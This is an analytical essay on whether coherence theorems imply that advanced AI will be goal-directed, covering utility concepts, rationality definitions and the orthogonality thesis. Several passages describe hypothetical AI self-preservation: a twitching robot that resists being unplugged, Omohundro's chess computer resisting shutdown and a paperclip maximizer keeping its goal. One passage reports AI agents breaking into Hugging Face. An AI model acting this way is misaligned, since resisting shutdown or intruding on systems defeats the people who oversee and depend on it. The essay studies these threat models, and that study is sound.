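One critic compared Thornley's claim to an essay titled "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Those theorems show that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together. The critic thought it useful to point out that they have a real loophole, because they leave out systems that use lotteries, but unproductive to announce that the theorems don't exist and list everyone who ever mentioned them as mistaken. This is a fair complaint about tone and labelling, since most readers would count the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a theorem about coherence. But the comparison fails in one respect, because someone who forgets to mention completeness has left out part of what the coherence argument was supposed to prove, while someone who forgets to mention lotteries has left out a condition of the voting theorems.

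Shah and Thornley's dispute over whether coherence theorems exist was verbal, judging by Chalmers's method of elimination, which bans the disputed term and checks whether any disagreement remains. Without the phrase "coherence theorem", both accept that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, then it is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. They also agree that nobody has proved this without assuming completeness and transitivity. Shah thought it harmless to leave out that condition, because an English summary of a theorem never lists every assumption, and thought it mattered more that the argument assumes an AI has preferences at all.

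Thornley's disagreement with Wentworth and Yudkowsky remains even if neither side uses the word "theorem". They expect a powerful system to fill any gaps in its preferences or lose out to systems that have none. Thornley expects that developers could train a capable system to keep its gaps. Who is right depends on facts about training, memory and self-modification. Until someone supplies those facts, the second step of the argument for AI risk needs an explicit extra premise, that advanced AI will have complete preferences. Money pumps support that premise only weakly. Thornley allows that ordinary training might produce expected-utility maximizers for other reasons, and that an AI with gaps in its preferences could still be dangerous.

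## Is a utility function something a machine has, or a description of its choices?

Suppose every objection to money-pump arguments fails, and advanced AI systems satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The theorem then guarantees that each system has a utility function, but "has" could mean two things. A car has an engine, which makes it move, and an average speed, which is calculated from how it moved. If an AI's utility function is like the engine, it produces the system's behaviour, and we can ask what it will make the system do next. If it is like the average speed, somebody has worked it out from what the system did, and it may be useless for predicting future behaviour.

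### Four things called utility

In debates about AI, "utility" can refer to at least four things.

- *As-if utility* describes a pattern of choices. The economist Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, illustrates it with fruit: an apple has more utility to someone than an orange if that person will take the apple when offered either.
- *Welfare* is how well someone's life goes. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, utility was roughly happiness, and people ought to maximize its total. A council that builds a playground because the children will gain more happiness than the neighbours lose is maximizing utility in this sense.
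- *A computed function* is part of a program. A route planner adds up the expected minutes for each route and picks the lowest total. A programmer can find that line of code, change minutes to miles and get different routes.
- *A goal held by an artificial agent* is what many writers on AI alignment mean by "utility". If an AI is trying to fill the world with paperclips, an outcome has higher utility exactly when it contains more paperclips, however bad it is for everyone else. Such an agent is also supposed to have beliefs about what its actions will cause, and to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a large chance of a small gain.

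The function a system computes can differ from the function that fits its choices, from its users' welfare, and from any goal it has. Suppose the route planner's map shows a bridge that closed ten years ago, so it keeps sending drivers to the riverbank, where they have to turn round. The planner computes a function that counts minutes on the old map, but an economist who saw only the journeys might fit one that values trips to the river. The drivers' welfare falls. The planner hardly has the goal of getting anyone across town quickly, since it would do nothing to reopen the bridge even if it could.

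Friedman expects as-if utility and happiness to correspond closely, because people mostly choose what makes them happy. But one can't be substituted for the other. Suppose a tenant ranks three flats, and an economist assigns them utilities of 1, 2 and 3, from worst to best. Utilities of 1, 4 and 9 would describe the tenant's choices equally well, because the order is the same. But an ethicist who is housing two such tenants and wants to maximize their total welfare would get different answers from the two scales. On the first, giving both tenants middling flats (2 + 2) is as good as giving one the best flat and the other the worst (3 + 1). On the second, the unequal arrangement is better, by 10 to 8. Choices between gambles would narrow down each tenant's scale, but wouldn't make one tenant's utilities comparable with the other's.

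Forum writers noticed the problem early. *The Difference Between Utility and Utility*, a 2009 post, separated the economist's utility from the ethicist's and quoted an older blog post's warning that anyone who reasons about one through the other is "on shaky ground". In 2012 a commenter distinguished "utilityA", which economists use to predict people, from "utilityB", a function inside a program. UtilityB takes a description of the world as its input, so it depends on the world only through that description. The commenter expected a powerful maximizer of utilityB to tamper with its own inputs, and thought nobody knew how to build a maximizer of utilityA. Even if the prediction about tampering is wrong, the comment identified a step that people skip when they argue from "the program maximizes a function" to "the program will rearrange the world".

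Ozzie Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute wants to write utility functions into programs and use them to make decisions. In 2024 Gooen reported that the term "utility function" still caused frequent confusion, both inside the institute and when it explained its work to others, and proposed a long list of distinctions. These included whether a function records someone's ultimate values or just their preferences between particular things, and whether it is an estimate or a running program.

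One reader found the project worrying because they thought the most dangerous AI design imaginable would be a maximizer with a fixed utility function. Gooen replied that a list of how valuable various charity projects seem is a utility function, and hardly anyone finds such lists scary. The reader meant a goal held by an artificial agent, while Gooen meant a table of numbers that people consult. They could still disagree about how much power to give a program that acts on the table, but they could discuss that without using the phrase "utility function".

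### A robot that twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed that any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function. One of the examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose a random number generator controls its motors, and it twitches left, right and left again before someone unplugs it. Three twitches in two directions give eight possible histories. If we assign utility 1 to left–right–left and 0 to the other seven, the robot has achieved the highest possible utility.

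For a system that responds to what it observes, Shah assigns utility one step at a time. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is the next action, then

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system's policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and a system that ever acted differently would score less. A commenter pointed out that the scoring rule needs a small fix if behaviour can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the third twitch tips the robot off a table, so that it stops with 3 points. If it had kept still at the third step and then twitched until the tenth, it would have scored 9. The fix is to give the robot 0 at every step after it first departs from its policy.

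A function built this way can't help us predict what a system will do, because we can write it down only once we know what the system does. If the robot breaks at noon, the function that fits it assigns 1 to breaking at noon. A second robot, which is trying to twitch as many times as possible over the next century, also maximizes a utility function. But unlike the first robot, it has twitching as its goal, so it has a reason to protect its power supply, and a capable one might resist anyone who came to unplug it.

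A 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarizes the argument that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The reply calls this technically sound but holds that Shah missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. If the argument is sound, mathematics alone cannot establish the third step of the case for AI risk (the system pursues goals) from the second (it behaves as if it maximized expected utility).

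Shah argues that even an intelligent machine could do nothing but twitch. It could contain a model of the world good enough to show how to bring about almost any outcome, but have nothing connecting that model to its motors. This is a reply to the objection that twitching robots aren't intelligent, while the argument for AI risk is about systems that are. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, which the theorem doesn't include.

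Shah's essay leaves open the possibility that advanced AI will be goal-directed. It sets aside the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and Shah has since said they probably will. Shah also expects a system that explicitly computes expected utility to be goal-directed most of the time. An explicit function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the machine, and simple functions tend to describe goals. The function for a robot that responds at random to every possible history would need a table too large to store.

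The construction also weakens a companion argument, that an AI with even a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. A function over complete histories is slightly wrong if it assigns 1 instead of 0 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, but that error would not cause a catastrophe. The argument is worrying when the error concerns something broad, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality. But a function about such things already describes a goal, so the argument assumes that the AI has goals, which the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

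### What utility is allowed to depend on

Shah's construction works because a function over complete histories can depend on anything in those histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays to travel home. This person wanted to visit Paris for a while and then return, so the airline hasn't money-pumped them, even though they end up back where they started with less money.

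The same freedom can make the Allais choices consistent. In these, a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million 0.85 and nothing 0, but getting nothing after turning down a certain million has a utility of −1. The certain million then has a higher expected utility than the gamble (0.85 against 0.80), and in the second pair the chance of $5 million has the higher expected utility (0.45 against 0.425). The choices are now consistent because we have split one outcome, getting nothing, into two.

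We can explain away any apparent inconsistency this way, so the axioms rule something out only after someone has fixed which outcomes count as the same. The theorem is then useful. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and a ranking replaces those 45 comparisons with a list of ten. There are infinitely many gambles over the ten outcomes, but if the axioms hold, ten utilities are enough to settle every choice between them. In a world without chance, most of the axioms would have nothing to apply to, leaving little besides transitivity, which seems unlikely to imply on its own that machines will seize power.

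An economist's claim that a shopper maximizes utility can be false because economists decide what counts as an outcome before they look at the choices. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. One day an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. Another day an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each day the shopper spends $10 when the other day's basket would have cost $8. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no utility function over apples and bread fits both choices.

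| | Cost of 2 apples, 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples, 2 loaves | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, loaves $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 apples, 4 loaves |
| Apples $2, loaves $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

Each day, the basket that the shopper passed over was $2 cheaper. On the first day, those $2 would have turned 4 apples and 2 loaves into 5 apples and 2½ loaves, for exactly $10. If the shopper always likes having more, this larger basket is better than 4 apples and 2 loaves. Since the shopper could afford it and still bought 2 apples and 4 loaves,

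*u*(2, 4) ≥ *u*(5, 2½) > *u*(4, 2).

Similarly, the second day gives *u*(4, 2) ≥ *u*(2½, 5) > *u*(2, 4). No function satisfies both days' inequalities, so this shopper doesn't maximize any utility function that depends on the goods and rises with them.

The shopper broke the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Buying one basket reveals a preference for it over any other the shopper could have afforded. A chain of such purchases can reveal a preference between two baskets even if the shopper never chose one when the other was affordable. GARP forbids a shopper who has revealed a preference for *x* over *y* from buying *y* when *x* costs less.

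The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases obeys GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with the goods fits all of them. The proof also yields a calculation. For each purchase *i*, look for a utility *U*ᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, the value of an extra dollar on that day, such that for every pair of purchases

*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket *j* at day *i*'s prices − amount spent on day *i*).

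The shopper's two days require *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

This is a real test because it requires that utility depend only on what is in the basket and that more be better. If utility could also depend on the day, we could say that the shopper is keen on bread on the first day and on apples on the second, which is the same kind of utility function we gave the twitching robot. If more didn't have to be better, we could give utility 1 to each of the two baskets the shopper bought and 0 to every other basket. Even with both restrictions, the records have to include purchases that could have failed the test. If prices never change and the shopper just has more to spend each week, and spends all of it, no series of purchases can break GARP.

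Passing the test doesn't show that the shopper calculates anything, because the economist's utility function only describes choices. But the description can be wrong, since the economist decided what utility could depend on before seeing the data. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) impose a similar restriction when they study whether someone can give a coherent account of their decisions. Their model takes the states of the world and the utilities as given, so nobody can justify a strange decision by inventing a preference that fits it.

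### What was the original claim?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Shah's core argument but thought it addressed a claim that Yudkowsky hadn't made. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. The essay that Shah criticized, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives this reading some support. It assumes from the start that the reader prefers some apples to others, for whatever reason, and asks only whether the reader's trades are consistent with one another.

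Shah replied that intentions hardly matter, because readers come away believing that the theorem implies goals. That is a fair defence of writing the essay, but it also means that this part of the dispute is about how people read Yudkowsky. Kosoy and Shah agree about the mathematics. Kosoy conceded that the conditional claim is vacuous without further constraints on the utility function, and took this as a reason to look for better theorems.

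Grace defends a stronger connection. Shah's argument is about logical implication, whereas people who worry about AI want to know which behaviour is likely. An observer can find a utility function for anything a system does, but the system may also have internal preferences, and these may conflict. Grace compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple sit together happily. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

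Grace's example of a machine in this position is an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym.

1. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week.
2. It upgrades to one with morning classes at $7.
3. It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings.

The owner now pays $6 a week for roughly what $5 would have bought, since evening visitors can't attend morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, perhaps one that values agreeing to things. But suppose the program actually wants its owner to have a gym membership, wants the membership to be good, and wants its owner to have money, but weighs these goals differently in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money it would rather save, and the program, its makers or its competitors may change that.

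Grace also argues that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. A system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and work more effectively toward one outcome, like a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

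This is a sensible answer to Shah, but it changes the meaning of "preference". Shah meant preferences that an observer infers from behaviour, while Grace means something inside the machine that produces the behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference, and that the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has none. In a later comment, Grace described always having read these arguments as leading from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah's essay was about whether a system has goals at all, so much of what Grace defends is compatible with it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since humans have been under this kind of pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices.

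### Resources as a measuring stick

John Wentworth objected that "all behaviour maximizes utility" is wildly misleading. In Wentworth's view, the more useful coherence theorems are about resources. A system prefers X to Y, in this sense, if it spends resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state while spending strictly less in every possible case, it has wasted resources and isn't maximizing expected utility. Wentworth would apply this test even to the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. If the bacterium wasted energy, it would fail the test, and biologists would learn something about it.

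The test requires us to know what counts as a resource, and to assume that the system doesn't care about the resource for its own sake. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* includes a similar condition in its money-pump example. Someone who pays to trade one fruit for another until they are back to the fruit they started with has lost money. This is a loss by their own standards because money buys fruit and they would rather have any fruit than none. A twitching robot has no use for money or energy, so we can't measure its preferences by how much of either it gives up.

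Another forum commenter described a classroom with a pretend stock market, where the pupils don't care about ending up with pretend money but love making prices match their favourite numbers. These pupils would pass up obvious profits, yet it would be odd to call them incoherent. Someone replied that they would soon run out of money, leaving the market to more careful traders. The pupils aren't irrational, but the market still comes to look as if everyone in it wanted money. The reply helps predict AI behaviour only if AI systems face similar competition.

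Shah told Wentworth that coherence theorems do have implications once we add an assumption about resources, and that the essay criticized only arguments that lack such an assumption. Wentworth accepted this and concluded that they basically agreed.

Wentworth returned to the issue in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which restricts value to the state of the world at one final time. If all final states have the same value, every policy maximizes it, so a utility function is informative only if it assigns different values to some final states. For example, a delivery robot can reach either a north dock or a south dock from both the yard and the gate, but it always goes north from the yard and south from the gate. If it maximizes a function of its final position alone, the first choice implies that the north dock has at least as much value as the south dock, and the second implies the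 reverse, so the two must have equal value. A preference about where it ends up therefore can't explain which dock it chooses. It might instead be taking the shorter route or following painted lines.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in the "state". If it includes a record of where the robot started, a function of the final state can again fit any behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov assumption). Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that systems built on deep neural networks construct their own states from what they observe, and may never reach ones that meet this assumption. We therefore can't just take the list of outcomes for such a system from its designer.

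### Training as the missing premise

In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection had lost track of the original argument. He granted that a system could in principle have an unlimited preference for histories in which it trades cherries for bananas, bananas for apples and apples for cherries. But he argued that almost any training that scores a system on later results would penalize strategies that go in circles, so such a preference wouldn't survive. He gave the example of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that agents full of arbitrary local preferences would have been too disorganized to do it.

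One reply divided the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason still to be given. The second is that if outcomes are what matter to a highly competent agent, it will seek power and resources. Shah had pointed out only that the first part needs a reason. Yudkowsky's comment provides a good one, since developers already train models on long tasks by rewarding them for results that a program can check. The person who replied also expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume this without argument.

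The commenters then disagreed about whether the claim about training had always been part of the "coherence arguments". One used the phrase for a whole family of arguments, including this one. Another used it only for the claim that if an agent is good at steering towards outcomes, it acts like a utility maximizer. They were disagreeing about what the phrase means. Both can accept that training selects for systems that steer towards outcomes and that such systems behave consistently, and whether the phrase covers both claims makes no difference to AI risk.

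Once the premise about training is added, the argument no longer switches from one sense of "utility" to another. It also becomes a prediction about what certain training methods produce, rather than a deduction from axioms that every capable system must satisfy. Evidence can count against that prediction. One reason it could be wrong is that a system can score well on outcomes in training without having the scored outcome as its goal.

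### What they still disagree about

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that people switch between claiming that a system can be represented as a utility maximizer and claiming that it will look like one internally. The commenter found the first claim unobjectionable and the second alarming, but thought nobody had properly argued for the second. Banning the word "utility", as Chalmers's method recommends, makes the switch difficult. The first claim becomes "some ranking of complete histories puts what the system did at the top", which nobody disputes. The second becomes "the system chooses its actions based on what it predicts they will lead to", and people disagree about how far this will be true of advanced AI.

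The term "goal-directed" can cause the same trouble, even in arguments that avoid the word "utility". In the discussion under *contra strong coherence*, the post's author objects to using the term for two different ways of making decisions. One system might search through possible actions for the one that best serves a single fixed aim. Another might have learned many habits during training, each triggered by circumstances like those in which it was once rewarded. The two could behave alike on familiar tasks, but the author expects them to behave quite differently in extreme situations. Training on outcomes might produce either, so anyone who relies on Yudkowsky's premise has to say which one they expect.

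Kosoy and Shah also disagree about whether a machine can make plans without pursuing goals of its own. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds good routes and has never tried to acquire anything. Kosoy answers that Google Maps only searches a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent planner has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model will show that resources are useful. Kosoy also doesn't think it would help much to have people carry out the plans. People who blindly follow a plan they can't understand are acting as an extension of the machine, and people who can understand the plan might as well check it and let the machine carry it out. Shah thinks a system could find plans that lead to what people want without seeking resources itself, depending on how it finds them.

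## Does "rational" mean consistent, responsive to reasons, or effective?

Google Maps, Shah's example of a planner with no goals of its own, finds good routes within seconds. An AI researcher might call it rational because it does well with little computing time. An economist would first ask whether it ranks routes consistently. A philosopher might say the word doesn't apply, because the program can't consider whether the driver has a good reason to make the trip.

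Each of these meanings can lead people to draw a conclusion about advanced AI too readily. Someone who equates rationality with effectiveness may assume that effective machines will also have consistent preferences, although money-pump arguments support this only weakly. If rationality instead means responding to reasons, people may assume that a highly intelligent machine would notice that its goal was pointless and drop it.

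### Consistent preferences and good reasons

The University of Puget Sound's *What is rationality?*, part of an economics textbook, explains that to economists, a rational person must have consistent preferences and ignore irrelevant facts, such as money they have already spent. They need not be selfish or calculate flawlessly. By this standard, someone who would give up food, sleep and friendship for a bigger ball of string is as rational as anyone else, as long as their trades are consistent.

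In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists use a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual behaviour (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Suppose a doctor gives up a holiday to cover for a sick colleague. The choice ranks work above the holiday, even though the holiday would have made the doctor happier. Sen wrote that someone with no use for such distinctions might always choose consistently, yet "must be a bit of a fool". *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes Sen's own standard as "the exercise of reasoned scrutiny", which allows for consistency but requires more.

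Philosophers also study consistency, but between mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, rather than between choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop today and believes that this requires getting on their bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it. The entry contrasts this inconsistency with a failure to respond to reasons. Betting your life savings on a horse race is irrational because there are strong reasons against it, even if your beliefs and intentions are all consistent.

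Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasons can count against an aim, and not just against a way of pursuing it. David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On the instrumental view that descends from Hume, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to judge whether they should want it. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes two difficulties with this view. The first is that people often adopt it because they doubt that a scientific picture of the world has room for objective standards, but "take the means to your ends" is itself an objective standard. The second is that if having an aim were enough to give people reasons to pursue it, they could create reasons to pursue terrible aims just by adopting them.

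In the Stanford entry's example of the second difficulty, Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes that a cleaver would be the most violent weapon. It seems wrong to conclude that Jo has a strong reason to use a cleaver. One common solution is that rationality requires only that Jo's attitudes fit together, which Jo can achieve just as well by dropping the intention to kill Jay.

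Some philosophers now think that rationality is fundamentally about responding correctly to reasons, and that coherence is a by-product. A review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this view as a reaction against an older tradition. Others, such as John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. They still agree that people ought to respond to reasons, so it is debatable how much of the dispute is more than verbal.

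### Scoring well on a real machine

AI researchers usually judge a system by its results, but computing a good result takes time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguished four standards of rationality that differ in how they treat computation time.

- *Perfect rationality.* The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given the information it has. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because it would have to calculate instantly.
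- *Calculative rationality.* The agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality.* For each decision, the agent picks the best combination of thinking and acting. Working out how much to think also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.
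- *Bounded optimality.* The agent's program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine.

The mathematical difference between perfect rationality and bounded optimality is in what we maximize over. Let *V* be the expected utility of what happens when an agent acts in a range of environments *E*. A perfectly rational agent behaves according to

*f*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*f*, *E*), over all functions *f* from observations to actions.

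A bounded-optimal agent on a machine *M* runs the program

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run.

Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer playing tournament chess with 8 megabytes of program memory. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move but lose on time. The memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program with that score is bounded-optimal, even though nobody knows which one it is.

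They also analyse a machine that sorts letters. Suppose it can use one of three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time on only 30 percent of letters, for an average score of 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes on half of them and averages 0.25, so it is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

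Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem and need not appear in the program. So a bounded-optimal letter sorter is rational by their standard even if it has no goals and no consistent set of preferences could describe its choices.

Two 2026 papers define rationality as the gap between what a system achieves and the best it could have achieved. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare each action with the best action available in the same state. If *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards, the agent's loss is

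*Q*\*(*s*, best action) − *Q*\*(*s*, action taken).

If turning left is worth 10 points and turning right is worth 7, an agent that turns right loses 3. The sum of these expected losses over a whole run measures how far the agent falls short of perfect rationality. In experiments with two small simulated worlds, agents fell further short when they acted in a world that differed from the one they had trained in.

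This measure depends on the true value of each action, even if the agent had no way of knowing it. The Stanford entry describes Lois, who is about to eat a piece of fish without knowing that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but many philosophers would not call Lois irrational, because she is unaware of it. She could also be perfectly rational by Russell and Subramanian's definition, which uses only the information an agent has. Measured by true value, however, eating the fish is a serious failure of rationality. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be rational relative to its beliefs and still act badly. They chose the objective measure partly because the training of modern systems is mostly opaque.

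In a companion paper on language models, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), Qian and He define a model's "rational value risk" as the expected utility of ideal reasoning minus the expected utility of the model's own reasoning. On mathematics problems, they give a right answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and assume that ideal reasoning always scores 1, so the measure equals the model's error rate. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, had a risk of 0.042 on school word problems and 0.885 on competition problems. GPT-5.5, then a recent OpenAI model, had a risk of 0.431 on the competition problems. For conversations, which have no correct answers, they used a stronger model's replies as a stand-in for ideal reasoning. One model that judged its own replies had a risk of −0.002, which nominally means it did slightly better than ideal reasoning.

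These measurements are useful, but we don't ordinarily call a student irrational for failing a hard exam, and neither would economists or philosophers. Russell and Subramanian would do so only if a better program could have run on the same hardware. Effectiveness can also conflict with consistency. Qian and colleagues mention a set of axioms for rational learners that excludes many common algorithms because those algorithms sometimes try a random action to see what happens.

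### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

The difference between these meanings matters most for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here again means only skill at fitting means to ends, so a superintelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

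A popular objection is that a truly intelligent machine would realize that making paperclips is a stupid goal and do something more worthwhile. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the standard answer, close to Hume's, that an AI will use its intelligence to achieve its goals, not to conclude that they are pointless. The objection relies on rationality as responsiveness to reasons. A machine can pursue paperclips consistently and very effectively, so "stupid" can only mean that there are better reasons to pursue something else. There may be, but ignoring them would not make the machine any worse at making paperclips.

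*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects on different grounds. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence is never separate from values, and scenarios that separate the two completely are unrealistic. This claim about how minds develop doesn't depend on the meaning of "rational". But it offers limited reassurance, because AI systems don't have to evolve as animals did, and values that help an organism survive need not include concern for others.

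### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021) claim in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for AI risk rests on an equivocation. They reconstruct that argument as follows.

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

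Writers who defend premise 1 imagine something like a human mind, but better. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence and argue that it includes the ability to reflect on goals, since humans can do that. Premise 2 relies on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning, which Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that no single sense makes both true.

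| Meaning of "intelligence" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in premise 1, instrumental in premise 2 | True | True | The conclusion doesn't follow |
| General in both | True | Not credible without substantial new arguments | The argument fails |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful, because a narrow system may threaten nobody | True | The argument fails |

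Instrumental intelligence does not seem to be enough for both premises, though a defender might think it is. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they are harmless because they deal only with the board. Omohundro's chess computer is dangerous because its reasoning extends to the world outside the game, where people might turn it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to widen its view like the general should also be able to consider whether winning at chess matters.

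Müller and Cannon illustrate this with thoughts that an imaginary superintelligent Go player might have. Those who warn of AI risk suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, but they accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

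### Being able to reflect and having a reason to change

In the best reply, the machine can have every thought on the list. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

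There are exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer adopts the new goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does, the maximizer will agree because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong thesis, that intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment. The cases don't contradict the weaker thesis that almost any combination is possible in at least one environment.

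We can check the charge of equivocation by using Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word, here "intelligence". We replace it with a list of abilities that includes designing machines, predicting what people will do, running companies and passing ethics exams. Premise 1 becomes the claim that a system better than humans at all of these is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Premise 2 becomes the claim that a system with all of these abilities could have almost any final goal. Both premises are now about the same abilities, which removes the equivocation.

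Müller and Cannon would still reject the new premise 2, so their disagreement with Häggström is about more than the meaning of a word. They are also right that the definition of intelligence can make the thesis look easier to defend than it is. If "intelligence" just means skill at achieving whatever goals one has, it is hardly surprising that it can serve any goal. It is less obvious that someone could become superb at judging goals without their own goals changing.

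The word "utility" also changes meaning in this exchange. Müller and Cannon say the Go player should be able to think that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the statement is false and a superintelligent machine would not believe it. If utility instead means total pleasure minus total suffering, the machine could well believe the statement, but it would have no reason to care.

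Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people sometimes change their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that people experiment with goals because they don't know clearly what they ultimately want. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung compares an AI's final goal with the human drives to eat and breathe, which people don't revise by reflecting on them. Both suggestions are plausible for a machine with one clear and stable final goal, but neither shows that advanced AI will be such a machine. Häggström admits some circularity, since the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory under dispute.

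Moral philosophy might offer a way to make a superintelligent machine good. Häggström thinks this would require three claims to be true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. The forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues against Bostrom from the first claim, known as moral realism, and puts the chance that it is true at about 85 percent. But realism is only one of the three claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, but only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements come with motivation.

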